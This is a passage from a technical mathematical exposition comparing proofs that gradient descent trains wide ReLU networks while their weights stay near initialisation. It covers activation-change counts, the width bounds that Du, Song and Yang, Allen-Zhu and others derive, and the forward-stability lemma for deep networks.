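With R = 0.01, fewer than one neuron in a hundred can switch on a given input. (Raising the ReLU's threshold above zero lowers this count, because fewer Gaussian values lie near the new line.)

The trained weights depend on the starting weights, so a proof can't treat the trained weights as fixed vectors and the starting weights as a fresh random draw. It also can't check the infinitely many points of the ball one by one. The condition |w_r(0)·x_i| < R avoids both difficulties because it involves only the starting weights. Once those are drawn, the list of neurons that can change activation on x_i is fixed, and no weight setting in the ball can flip a neuron that is not on the list, regardless of how training reached that setting. Du and colleagues write their expectation for the change in the kernel itself, but the bound holds for every weight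 setting at once because of the size of this list.

### From neurons to the kernel matrix

The entry H_ij changes by at most the fraction of neurons that can switch on x_i or on x_j, and the average of that fraction is at most 4R/√(2π), about 1.6R. Summed over all n² entries, the average total change is at most 4n²R/√(2π). Markov's inequality turns an average into a guarantee: a quantity that is never negative exceeds its average divided by δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

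Σ_ij |H_ij − H_ij(0)| ≤ 4n²R/(√(2π)δ).

The spectral norm of a matrix is at most its Frobenius norm, which is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The kernel matrix therefore changes by at most λ0/4 in spectral norm if

R = √(2π)δλ0/(16n²) ≈ 0.16 δλ0/n².

Du and colleagues write this as cδλ0/n² with a small constant c. In the example it is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

### The width this requires

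The distance each neuron travels under gradient flow is at most R′ = 2√n‖y − u(0)‖/(λ0√m), as the previous section derived. Requiring R′ < R gives

m > (512/π) n⁵ ‖y − u(0)‖² / (λ0⁴δ²).

Each starting output has mean 0 and variance ½, so the expected squared error at the start is Σ_i (y_i² + ½), which grows in proportion to n. A second use of Markov's inequality bounds the squared error itself by a constant times n/δ, and the required width becomes n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

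If the squared starting error in the example is 200, the formula gives a width of about 3 × 10²⁰ neurons for fitting 100 training points. The published version of R′, which lacks the factor 2, would give about 8 × 10¹⁹. At the larger width, about 4 × 10¹³ neurons, or only about one in eight million, lie within R of changing activation on any given input.

### Finite steps

For gradient descent, no neuron moves further than 4√n‖y − u(0)‖/(λ0√m) from its starting value, which is twice the bound for gradient flow. The proof uses induction over steps, with the step lengths bounded by a geometric series.

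The outputs need more care, because some neurons may switch partway through a step. For each input x_i, Du and colleagues separate the neurons with |w_r(0)·x_i| ≥ R, which cannot switch, from the rest. A neuron that cannot switch stays on one straight piece of the ReLU for the whole step, so its effect on the output is exactly the one the kernel formula predicts. For the other neurons they use only the fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. With C a constant, the result is

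‖y − u(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + 2Cηn²R/δ + 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ + η²n²) ‖y − u(k)‖².

The term −ηλ0 is the decrease in error that a well-behaved kernel matrix would give. The n²R term accounts for leaving the neurons that might switch out of the kernel formula, and the n^(3/2)R term bounds how much those neurons could increase the error. The last term is the squared length of the change in the outputs. A radius R of order δλ0/n² makes both terms containing R small compared with ηλ0, and a step size of order λ0/n² does the same for the last term, so the factor is at most 1 − ηλ0/2.

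### Where the proof gives most away

At R = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the average change in any entry of H is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if all 10,000 entries changed by that much in the same direction, the spectral norm of the change would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The proof allows 0.025, which is a thousand times more. Markov's inequality contributes a factor of 10 (it is 1/δ). The other factor of 100 comes from bounding the spectral norm by the sum of all n² entries, when the norm grows only like n. Since the required width grows like 1/R², the factor of 1,000 makes it about a million times larger.

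It is harder to estimate how much the bound loses by taking the worst case over the ball. The count treats every neuron near its line as if training moved it the full distance R straight across, although training may move it along the line, away from it, or hardly at all. The proof then treats all these switches as lowering the same eigenvalue. The movement bound is also pessimistic, because its factor √n comes from assuming that all n inputs move a neuron in the same direction.

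### Sharper counts

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, keep the structure of the proof and tighten the probability. Whether one neuron starts near its line is independent of whether another does, so the fraction that does so hardly varies from draw to draw in a wide layer. Bernstein's inequality, which exploits this independence, shows that a given entry changes by more than 3R with probability at most e^(−mR/10). All n² entries then obey the bound at once, and the Frobenius norm of the change is at most 3nR. (The lemma prints 2nR, but its proof ends with 3R per entry. Only a constant is at stake.)

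The allowed radius grows from order δλ0/n² to order λ0/n, and the required width falls to n⁴/λ0⁴ times logarithms of n and 1/δ. In the example, the condition 3nR ≤ λ0/4 allows a radius of 8 × 10⁻⁵, and the gradient flow bound then requires about 10¹⁵ neurons instead of 3 × 10²⁰. Song and Yang use a smaller radius, λ0/(64n), which leaves room for finite steps.

They reach n² only for data that meet two conditions. The inner products between different inputs must be at most of order 1/√n, and the kernel matrix of a single random neuron must stay within a constant of its average in spectral norm. Mutually orthogonal inputs satisfy both, because a single neuron's matrix is then diagonal with entries 0 or 1, and the average matrix is diagonal with entries ½. But the number of mutually orthogonal inputs cannot exceed the input dimension.

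Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, bound the movement of the whole weight matrix instead of the movement of each neuron. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the network's gradients at the n training inputs, so the kernel matrix is JJᵀ, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs themselves. If at most N neurons change activation on any one input, then by Schur's inequality for entrywise products, J changes by at most √(N/m)‖X‖ in spectral norm. The smallest singular value of J starts near √λ0, so N may be as large as a small constant times mλ0/‖X‖².

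The neurons that switch on a given input with the least weight movement are those that start closest to their activation boundaries. Among m Gaussian numbers, the N smallest in absolute value lie within about N/m of zero, so switching N neurons takes a combined movement of at least order N^(3/2)/m. With the largest permitted N, this is of order √m λ0^(3/2)/‖X‖³. Training moves the weights by a combined distance of about √(n/λ0), regardless of width, so a width of order n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ is enough to keep the training movement below the movement needed to switch N neurons.

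In the worst case, where all the inputs point in nearly the same direction, ‖X‖² is close to n and the bound on the width is n⁴/λ0⁴ again. For random inputs spread over a sphere in d dimensions, with n between d and order d², ‖X‖² is about n/d and λ0 is roughly constant, so the bound falls to order n⁴/d³. Ignoring constants, this is 10⁷ for 10,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, compared with 10¹⁶ for n⁴.

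Munteanu and colleagues keep a radius of order λ0/n but reduce the distance each neuron travels. With their paired start and no factor 1/√m in the network, that distance is at most 4√n‖y‖/(λ0 m), which reduces the required width to order n²/λ0². Dropping the factor without the pairing would not reduce the width, because the starting output would grow like √m. In the example, with targets of ±1, the movement condition requires about 3 × 10⁸ neurons. By the Hoeffding estimate above, the starting kernel matrix requires more, so counting activation changes no longer determines the width.

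The last of these papers, *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (Kim, Lozano and Yang, 2020), examines later theorems by Arora, Du and co-workers instead of lowering the width. Those theorems give the starting weights a standard deviation τ that must shrink as n grows. Kim and colleagues argue that the theorems then fail because the trained weights stay close to the starting ones and the starting output shrinks with τ, so the trained output must also shrink and cannot reach the targets.

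The argument doesn't seem to work, because many tiny weight changes can add up to an output change of order 1, which is how every proof in this section reaches the targets. Du and colleagues' count also holds for any τ. The chance that a neuron can switch becomes 0.8R/τ, the allowed radius shrinks in proportion to τ, and the width grows by a factor of 1/τ², which gives exactly the width in the disputed theorem. The repair is still useful. It tracks y − u(0) instead of y, which removes the error term that made a small τ necessary, at a width slightly above n⁶/λ0⁴.

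| Proof | Width for the square loss, up to constants and logarithms | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) | – |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/λ0⁴ | Bernstein for Markov, Frobenius norm for the sum of entries |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ | Spectral norm throughout, combined movement |
| Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ0² | Starting output of zero, shorter path |

The powers of n understate how strongly the required width depends on the data, because λ0 can also shrink as n grows. If every input lies at least a distance s from every other input and from that input's negative, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove only that λ0 is at least s/(100n²). The width they require for such data is of order n⁹‖X‖⁶/s⁴.

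### How narrow can the network be?

The same paper reports experiments with small networks trained on random inputs with random targets, using 100 and 200 training points and up to 25 neurons and 25 input dimensions. Gradient descent began to succeed almost exactly where the number of weights, width times input dimension, passed the number of training points. With 25 input dimensions and 100 points, this happened at about four neurons. Gradient descent can therefore fit the data at such widths, but the experiments did not test whether the weights stayed close to their starting values, and no theorem here gives reason to expect that they would with four neurons.

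The lower limit of about n neurons for arbitrary data has a short geometric proof. Munteanu and colleagues place n points evenly around a circle with alternating labels. Rescaling an input by a positive factor does not change the sign of the output, so the points can be moved inwards onto the diamond |x_1| + |x_2| = 1. Along the diamond the output is piecewise linear and can bend only at the four corners and where a neuron switches, which each neuron does at two places. Alternating labels force at least one bend in every run of three neighbouring points, so the number of neurons m must grow in proportion to n.

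That leaves a gap between n and n²/λ0². Song and Yang list as an open problem whether order n neurons, up to logarithms and data-dependent quantities such as λ0, are enough for the ReLU.

### A margin instead of an eigenvalue

A classifier only has to get the signs of its outputs right, which is easier than matching arbitrary numbers. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) use this to avoid λ0 in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. They train the same network on labels y_i of ±1 with the logistic loss, the average of ln(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i))) over the training examples.

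Their assumption concerns a direction of improvement. Suppose some rule assigns to each possible starting weight vector z a vector v(z) of length at most 1, such that for every training example

y_i × E_z[ v(z)·x_i × 1{z·x_i > 0} ] ≥ γ,

where the average runs over Gaussian z. If each neuron moves in its assigned direction, reversed when its output weight is −1, every training output moves towards its correct label at a rate of at least γ. This γ is the margin, and it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

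For a target loss ε, let

λ = (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ/4).

Here λ is the distance the whole weight matrix should travel in the good direction to overcome the network's random starting outputs and bring the loss down to about ε. The theorem requires a width of at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ and a step size η of at most 1. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the loss averaged over the first T = ⌈2λ²/(ηε)⌉ steps is at most ε, and every neuron stays within 4λ/(γ√m) of its starting value before step T.

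At the smallest permitted width, this distance equals γ²/16. Unlike the radii in the square-loss proofs, it does not depend on n. The eigenvalue proofs must bound the combined effect of changes in all entries of an n-by-n matrix, while the margin proof treats one example at a time, so the number of examples enters only through a logarithm.

The margin proof uses the same Gaussian count. While every neuron is within 4λ/(γ√m) of its start, at most a fraction γ²/8 of the neurons have changed activation on any given input. Ji and Telgarsky take a reference weight matrix at distance λ from the start in the good direction and use the current gradients to predict its outputs. The good direction adds at least 3λγ/4 toward each correct label, the neurons that changed activation subtract at most λγ/2, and the starting output subtracts at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)). By the choice of λ, at least ln(4/ε) remains,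 so the reference matrix's loss is at most ε/4.

Each gradient step then brings the weights closer to the reference point, up to an allowance of ηε/2 in squared distance. Over T steps the allowances add up to about λ², so the weights stay within √2 λ of the reference. Each step also moves the weights in the good direction by an amount proportional to the sum of the examples' pulls. Since the weights cannot overshoot the reference by much, this sum is bounded, and so is the distance any neuron can travel. The first-exit argument of the previous section completes the argument.

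With n = 100, δ = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, λ is about 400 and the width is about 7 × 10¹⁴, which is no more practical than the square-loss figures. But with a million training examples and the same margin, the width would be only about 9 × 10¹⁴.

The result therefore depends on how γ changes as the data set grows. Linearly separable data with margin γ0 have γ = γ0/2, because every neuron can move in the same direction and half of them are active for any input. In a harder example, an XOR problem in d dimensions where only two coordinates determine the label, γ is at least 1/(60d), even though the data set can have up to 2^d points.

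Random labels remove this advantage, because Ji and Telgarsky show that γ then falls to order 1/√n for any inputs. (They print the upper bound as 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, but the constant cannot be right, since orthogonal inputs give a kernel margin of exactly 1/√(2n) for any labels, which is larger. The averaging argument gives √(5/n).) Since λ contains a factor 1/γ, the width 4096λ²/γ⁶ grows like 1/γ⁸. When γ is near 1/√n, the width grows like n⁴, the same power that Song and Yang need for arbitrary targets.

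Munteanu and colleagues reduce the required width from γ⁻⁸ to γ⁻² log n with the same paired start. Because the paired outputs cancel, the starting weights can be arbitrarily large without changing the starting output. Large starting weights put the neurons far from their switching lines but leave their gradients unchanged, so no neuron switches during training. The network then coincides with its linearised model, and the width only needs to be large enough for the good direction to exist among m random neurons. The same method would remove the movement condition for the square loss, leaving only the n²/λ0² needed for the starting kernel matrix.

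Ji and Telgarsky show that if the width is below √(d − 2)/4, the XOR data contain four points that, with probability ½, no linear model built from the starting gradients can separate. Gradient descent might still learn such data, but only by changing the network's activation patterns.

### Why logistic loss gives closeness only for a time

With the square loss, the errors decay exponentially as the outputs approach their targets, so the bound on movement holds throughout training. The logistic loss has no finite target, so even a correctly classified example has a positive loss and a gradient that pushes its output further from zero.

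If the loss goes to zero at a fixed width, the weights eventually leave any ball around their starting values. The gradient of the output with respect to all the weights has norm at most 1, so the output cannot change by more than the combined distance the weights move. A loss of ε on one example requires an output of about ln(1/ε) with the correct sign, so the weights must move a combined distance of at least about ln(1/ε) minus the size of the starting output.

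This appears in the theorem through λ, which contains ln(4/ε), and through the stopping time T. Lowering the target loss in the example from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the required width. After step T, the theorem gives no bound on the movement. The growth is only logarithmic in the loss, so a wide network can reach a very small loss while its neurons are still close to their starting weights.

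Because the weights stay close to their starting values up to the stopping time, we can also bound the error on new data. The Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a class of functions can fit random noise, is at most ρ√(m/n) for networks in which every neuron lies within ρ of its start. With ρ = 4λ/(γ√m), the width m cancels and the bound becomes 4λ/(γ√n). Ji and Telgarsky conclude that about 1/(γ⁴ε²) training examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a test error of ε.

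## Counting activation changes through many layers

In a two-layer network, every hidden neuron receives the input x, which training never changes, so a neuron can change sign on x only if its own weights move. In a deeper network, a neuron above the first hidden layer receives the output of the layer below, which changes during training, so the neuron can switch even if its own weights stay fixed. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1) that receives (1, 0.9) from the layer below has inner product 0.1, so it is on. If training raises the 0.9 to 1.1, the inner product becomes −0.1 and the neuron switches off.

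When a neuron in one layer switches on or off, it changes the next layer's input, which can switch more neurons there. A proof for deep networks has to bound both the number of switches and the change in each layer's input, and each bound depends on the other.

### Why the obvious induction fails

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, prove such bounds for a fully connected ReLU network with L trained hidden layers of m neurons each. Layer ℓ computes

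g_ℓ = W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1) and h_ℓ = max(g_ℓ, 0),

where the maximum applies to each entry. The vector h_ℓ is the signal that layer ℓ passes on, and the entries of g_ℓ are its pre-activations. The starting weights have variance 2/m. A random matrix at the input end and another at the output end do not train.

The variance includes a factor of 2 so that, at the starting weights, an input of length 1 produces a signal of length close to 1 in every layer.

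The ball around initialisation here contains all weight settings in which every W_ℓ is within ω of its starting value in spectral norm. The starting matrices have spectral norm about 2√2 ≈ 2.8, so at ω = 0.001 each matrix moves by at most about one part in 2,800. Du and colleagues limited the movement of each neuron's weights separately, whereas bounding the spectral norm limits the combined effect on a layer. For an input of length 1, the weight movement changes the layer's m pre-activations by amounts whose squares sum to at most ω².

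The simplest way to bound the change in activations is one layer at a time. At each layer, the change in the weights adds at most ω times the length of the signal, and the starting weights multiply the change from the layer below by at most 2.8. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) writes out this recursion, which earlier proofs had used. For L layers, the recursion gives a bound of the form C^L ω, where C is a constant. With ω = 0.001, 20 layers and a signal of length about 1, the bound on the change is about 600,000.

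The factor 2.8 applies only to the direction that W_ℓ stretches most. That direction is unrelated to the one that the next random matrix stretches most, so using 2.8 at every layer gives a bound that is far too large. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the starting network, with its on/off states held fixed, stretches a vector by at most order √L, however many layers the vector passes through. Training changes both the weights and the on/off states, so they still need to know how many neurons have switched.

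If few neurons switch in the lower layers, the signal changes little, so few neurons switch in the next layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that each step is easy to prove on its own, but that alternating between them multiplies the constants once per layer.

### The forward-stability lemma

Their forward-stability lemma avoids this growth. It requires

ω ≤ 1/(C L^(9/2) log³ m)

for a large enough constant C. With high probability over the starting weights, every weight setting in the ball then satisfies two bounds in every layer, for every training input:

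- at most order mω^(2/3)L neurons have changed sign;
- the signal has changed by at most order ωL^(5/2)√(log m).

At m = 10⁶, log³ m is about 2,600, so even with L = 1 and C = 1, ω limits the weights to moving only about 0.0004. With ten layers the limit is about 10⁻⁸. But the limit depends on the width only through a logarithm, while the distance that gradient descent travels in the convergence proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues shrinks like 1/√m, times a factor that depends on the training set. The weights of a wide enough network therefore stay inside the ball. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice training often moves the weights outside it.

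As in the two-layer case, the network can fit the data while its weights stay in a small ball around their starting values. Moving the weights by ω can change the output by order ω√m, which is about 1 for m = 1,000,000 neurons and ω = 0.001.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

For one layer and one input, the question is how many of the starting pre-activations can change sign when a vector of length δ is added to them.

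The starting pre-activations are independent Gaussians with standard deviation √(2/m), which is 0.0014 for a million neurons. The two-layer count used a limit R on how far each neuron moves, but here only the total length δ of the perturbation is limited. The perturbation may be large on a few neurons and zero on the rest, so no single distance separates the neurons that can switch from those that cannot.

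Allen-Zhu and colleagues choose a threshold ξ and count neurons whose preactivations start within ξ of zero separately from the rest. A neuron starts in this range with probability at most 0.56ξ√m, by the Gaussian count in the previous section, so about ξm^(3/2) neurons do, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that all of these switch.

A neuron that starts further than ξ from zero can switch only if the perturbation moves it by more than ξ, which adds more than ξ² to the perturbation's squared length, δ². So at most δ²/ξ² such neurons can switch. The published bound is 4δ²/ξ² because the proof reserves half of ξ for a different kind of perturbation, needed for the induction over layers.

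Raising the threshold increases the first count and decreases the second. For m = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻³, ignoring constants, the counts are as follows.

| Threshold ξ | Neurons that start within ξ of zero | Neurons that can switch from further away |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁵ | 10² |

Choosing ξ so that the two counts are equal minimizes their total up to a constant factor. Setting ξm^(3/2) = δ²/ξ² gives ξ = δ^(2/3)/√m and a total of about mδ^(2/3).

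In the first trained layer, δ is about ω because the input signal has length about 1 and has not changed. For ω = 10⁻³, the bound allows about 10⁴ sign changes, or 1 per cent of the neurons. (This ω is slightly too large for the lemma even at L = 1, so the example only illustrates the count.) If the same perturbation were spread evenly over the layer, each pre-activation would move by δ/√m = 10⁻⁶. Only the roughly mδ = 10³ neurons whose pre-activations start that close to zero could change sign.

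Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, independently reached the same exponent for classification instead of regression. They show that at most 2m^(3/2)β neurons start within β of zero, and they choose β to have the same form, ω^(2/3)/√m times a power of the depth.

### A perturbation that reaches the bound

For a single layer and a single input, the exponent 2/3 in the bound mδ^(2/3) cannot be improved. Among m Gaussian starting pre-activations of typical size 1/√m, the i-th smallest in absolute value is about i/m^(3/2). The smallest perturbation that switches k neurons pushes the k pre-activations closest to zero just past it. Its squared length is the sum of i²/m³ for i from 1 to k, which is about k³/m³. Setting this equal to δ² gives k ≈ mδ^(2/3).

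With the constants restored, the squared length is (π/3)k³/m³, so a perturbation of length 10⁻³ can switch about 9,800 of a million neurons. The two-threshold bound, including its factor of 4, is only about twice that number.

Moving the weights within the ball can produce this perturbation. Let u be the perturbation and h the layer's input. Adding the matrix u hᵀ/‖h‖² to the weights adds exactly u to the pre-activations, and this matrix has spectral norm ‖u‖/‖h‖. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's two-layer proof has the same trade-off in the other scaling.

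The example does not show that one movement of size ω could do this on many inputs at once, or in every layer, so it does not rule out a better bound for those cases. It also does not show that the factor L is necessary.

### Why the bound covers every point in the ball

There is no reason to expect gradient descent to move the neurons closest to switching more than the others. With one training input and one output, the first gradient step changes the preactivation of each active neuron in the last hidden layer in proportion to its output weight, which is independent of how far the preactivation is from zero.

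If the whole perturbation were independent of the starting weights, the bound on sign changes would be much smaller. A neuron whose pre-activation moves by c would switch with probability at most 0.28c√m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute movements of all m neurons sum to at most √m δ, so the expected number of sign changes would be at most 0.28mδ, however the perturbation is distributed across the neurons. In the example, this bound is 280, compared with 9,800 in the worst case. The exponent on δ is 2/3 instead of 1 because the perturbation in the proof may depend on the starting weights.

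The trained weights depend on the random initial weights, and after many steps the dependence is too complicated to describe. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore prove bounds that hold simultaneously for all weights in a ball around the initial ones, and call the result stability against adversarial perturbation. *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* (2019) gives the same reason for taking the worst case.

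Like the two-layer count, the two-threshold count works here because it applies probability only to the starting weights. The bound on the neurons that start further from zero uses only arithmetic on squared lengths, so it holds for any vector, even one that depends on the random draw.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the large polynomial factors in their theorems to this worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink, and expect much better bounds for smooth activations. Smooth activations do have a better rate for a related quantity, the distance between the kernel of a randomly initialised finite network and its infinite-width limit. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a rate of m^(−1/2) for smooth activations, up to logarithmic factors, and contrasts it with a rate of the m^(−1/6) type for deep ReLU networks.

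Special cases of ReLU training can also produce fewer switches than the worst case. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks in which only the biases train, and finds that the number of switches per input grows at most like √m. Ignoring constants, that is 10³ for a million neurons, the same as for an evenly spread perturbation. The worst-case bound for weights that move by 1/√m is m^(2/3), or 10⁴.

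### Splitting the perturbation in two

In deeper layers, part of the perturbation comes from the layers below, and the proof has to bound it without multiplying constants at each step. Allen-Zhu and colleagues start from an exact formula for the change in the pre-activations of layer ℓ as a sum over layers a = 1, …, ℓ, where each layer contributes two disturbances.

The weight disturbance is the change in W_a applied to the signal that layer a currently receives. The switching disturbance is the starting weights of layer a applied to a vector x. For each neuron in layer a − 1 whose pre-activation changed sign, x contains the current pre-activation, up to sign, and its other entries are zero. Both disturbances then travel up to layer ℓ through the starting weights and the starting on/off states, so the proof never has to multiply the changed matrices together.

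The weight disturbances together contribute at most order ωL^(3/2), because there are at most L of them, each has length about ω, and passing up through the layers stretches each by a factor of at most order √L.

The switching disturbances could bring back the exponential growth. A neuron that changed sign has crossed zero, so its current pre-activation is no larger in magnitude than the distance it moved. The norm of x is therefore at most the norm of the whole change in that layer's pre-activations. Using only this fact, the proof would bound each layer's change by a multiple of the sum of all the changes below it, and that bound would grow exponentially with depth.

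But x is also sparse. Only about s = mω^(2/3)L of its m entries are non-zero. When a random matrix multiplies a fixed vector, the result is spread over all m neurons, with entries of typical size ‖x‖/√m. Since x depends on the starting weights, the proof must cover every vector with at most s non-zero entries, and there are roughly m^s ways of choosing where those entries go. For some of these vectors a few entries of the result will be unusually large. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that the result always splits into two parts:

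- a spread part, in which no entry exceeds 2√(log m/m) times the length of x;
- a concentrated part, whose total length is at most order √(s/m) log m times the length of x.

The fewer neurons have switched, the shorter the concentrated part is.

The induction bounds the two parts of the change in the pre-activations separately. In every layer, the concentrated part has length at most order ωL^(3/2), and each entry of the spread part is at most order ωL^(5/2)√(log m/m). Across all m neurons, the spread part can be longer than the concentrated part, and it accounts for the factor L^(5/2) in the lemma's bound on the signal.

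However, the spread part switches few neurons and adds little to the next switching disturbance. Suppose each of its entries is at most ε/√m. It can then switch only neurons that start within about ε/√m of zero, and there are about mε of them. Each adds at most about ε²/m to the squared length of x, for a total of about ε³, while the squared length of the spread part itself can be as large as ε². With ε = 0.001, a spread part of length 0.001 therefore contributes a vector of length only about 0.00003 to the next switching disturbance.

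The concentrated part does feed back, but weakly. Each switching disturbance starts with a vector x of length at most order ωL^(3/2). Its concentrated part is shorter by the factor √(s/m) log m, which equals ω^(1/3)L^(1/2) log m. Up to L of these add up to order ω^(4/3)L³ log m. Compared with the ωL^(3/2) that the weight disturbances contribute, this is smaller by the factor

ω^(1/3) L^(3/2) log m.

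The proof needs the factor ω^(1/3)L^(3/2) log m to be at most a small constant. Cubing both sides gives the lemma's limit on ω: it must be at most a small constant divided by L^(9/2) log³ m.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues track one constant explicitly to show that it does not grow from layer to layer. If c is the constant in the √L bound for the starting network, the weight disturbances contribute at most about 2cωL^(3/2), and all the other terms together contribute at most another 2cωL^(3/2). The concentrated part is therefore at most 4cωL^(3/2) in every layer. Substituting δ of order ωL^(3/2) into the two-threshold count gives mω^(2/3)L sign changes, which explains the factor L in the lemma.

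The argument also needs fresh randomness in every layer. In a feedforward network, each layer has its own independent starting matrix, so the starting pre-activations are independent Gaussians given the signal that arrives, and the single-layer count applies. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step of a sequence, so it has no fresh randomness after the first step. *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) developed the double induction for this harder case first. The feedforward paper appeared shortly afterwards and simplified the 80-page proof to 30 pages. For a movement of Δ/√m, the recurrent lemma bounds the sign changes by order Δ^(2/3)m^(2/3), leaving aside a further factor. This is the same mω^(2/3) bound with ω = Δ/√m.

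### An induction without the split

Li and colleagues complete the induction with a shorter argument. For any two numbers a and b, max(a, 0) − max(b, 0) equals (a − b) times some factor between 0 and 1. They use this to write the change in the signal as a sum of weight disturbances only. Sign changes now alter the layer operators (the matrices that carry each disturbance upwards) at the neurons that switched, instead of appearing as separate disturbances.

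As long as at most about m/(L² log m) neurons in each layer have switched, the altered operators stretch a vector by a factor of at most order L√(log m). Up to L disturbances of length about ω add up, so the signal changes by at most order ωL²√(log m). The two-threshold count then gives at most order mω^(2/3)L^(4/3)(log m)^(1/3) sign changes in the next layer. If ω is below order 1/(L⁵ log² m), that number is below m/(L² log m), and the induction continues to the following layer.

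Constants do not build up across layers, because the proof requires only that the sign changes in the lower layers stayed under the limit. The bound on the signal restarts from ω at each layer.

Ignoring logarithms, the three proofs for feedforward networks compare as follows.

| Proof | Sign changes per layer | Change in the signal | Largest allowed ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | mω^(2/3)L | ωL^(5/2) | L^(−9/2) |
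| Zou and colleagues | mω^(2/3)L^(4/3) | ωL² | L^(−11) |
| Li and colleagues | mω^(2/3)L^(4/3) | ωL² | L^(−5) |

Zou and colleagues also need a limit on ω that depends on the number and separation of the training examples, because they state the stability bounds together with a lower bound on the gradient. The exponent of ω is the same in every row. The proof that splits the perturbation gives the best bound on the number of sign changes and allows the largest ball, while the other two give a slightly better bound on the signal. For ten layers, again ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest allowed ω is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 10⁻⁵ for Li and colleagues and 10⁻¹¹ for Zou and colleagues.

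All three lemmas cover a finite set of inputs, normally the training set. Li and colleagues extend the bound on the signal to every input of length 1, which they need to bound the error on new data. They place a grid of points on the sphere of inputs, so fine that two neighbouring points produce nearly the same signal even if every layer stretches the gap between them by the constant C. The number of grid points is exponential in both the depth L and the input dimension d. But the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the exponential factor C^L increases the width by about one factor of L, and the input dimension adds a factor of d.

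## How sparse sign changes keep the layer operators stable

The forward-stability lemma's bound on the signal is enough to control the network's output, but gradient descent also needs gradients. The gradient for a lower layer passes backwards through the on/off states of all the layers above it, so the number of sign changes matters even when each one barely affects the forward signal.

For one input, the diagonal matrix D_ℓ has a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron in layer ℓ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The signal is then h_ℓ = D_ℓ W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1), and a layer operator is a product such as W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1. If a neuron's pre-activation moves from 0.000001 to −0.000001, the signal it passes on barely changes, but its entry in D_ℓ drops from 1 to 0. The change in D_ℓ therefore has spectral norm 1 as soon as one neuron switches, however little the weights have moved.

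Let D′ be the change in the on/off states. Multiplying norms gives a bound on W_2 D′ W_1 that does not shrink with ω, the radius of the ball around initialisation. A starting weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 2.8, so the bound is 2.8 × 1 × 2.8, or about 8, however small ω is. But the number of non-zero entries in D′ does shrink with ω, and a random matrix has a small norm when restricted to small sets of neurons.

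### Random matrices between small sets of neurons

Between two layers of a million neurons each, the weights connecting s chosen neurons in one layer to s in the next form an s-by-s block of the starting matrix. Standard bounds for Gaussian matrices put the block's spectral norm at about the following values.

| Neurons in each set | Sets chosen in advance | Worst choice of both sets |
|---|---|---|
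| 100 | 0.028 | at most 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | at most 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Which neurons switch depends on the random weights, so a proof needs the worst-case values in the last column. Even in the worst case, a block between two sets of 100 neurons shrinks every vector to at most about an eighth of its length, although the full matrix can nearly triple a vector's length.

Lemma 7.3 of Allen-Zhu and colleagues extends this to products of many layers. With high probability over the starting weights, any run of consecutive layers, with its on/off states fixed at their starting values, satisfies four bounds:

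- it stretches any vector by at most order √L;
- it at most doubles the length of a vector with no more than order m/(L log m) non-zero entries;
- if only that many entries of the result count, it stretches any vector by at most a constant;
- if the input vector has at most s non-zero entries and only s entries of the result count, it multiplies the length by at most order √(s log m/m).

The random layers nearly preserve the length of any one fixed vector, except with probability about e^(−cm/L) for some constant c. The proof extends this to all vectors whose non-zero entries lie in a given set of about m/L positions, using a grid of roughly e^(c′m/L) vectors that comes close to every one of them. If the set is small enough, c′ is smaller than c, and the bound holds on the whole grid at once with high probability. An arbitrary vector splits into order L pieces of this kind. By Cauchy–Schwarz,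 the lengths of L pieces add up to at most √L times the length of the whole vector, which explains the factor √L in the first bound.

The last bound uses the randomness of the final weight matrix. After the other layers have acted on a vector, multiplying by this matrix gives Gaussian entries with standard deviation of order 1/√m. Taking the worst case over roughly m^(2s) pairs of sparse supports raises the combined size of s entries to order √(s log m/m).

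### Expanding the perturbed operator

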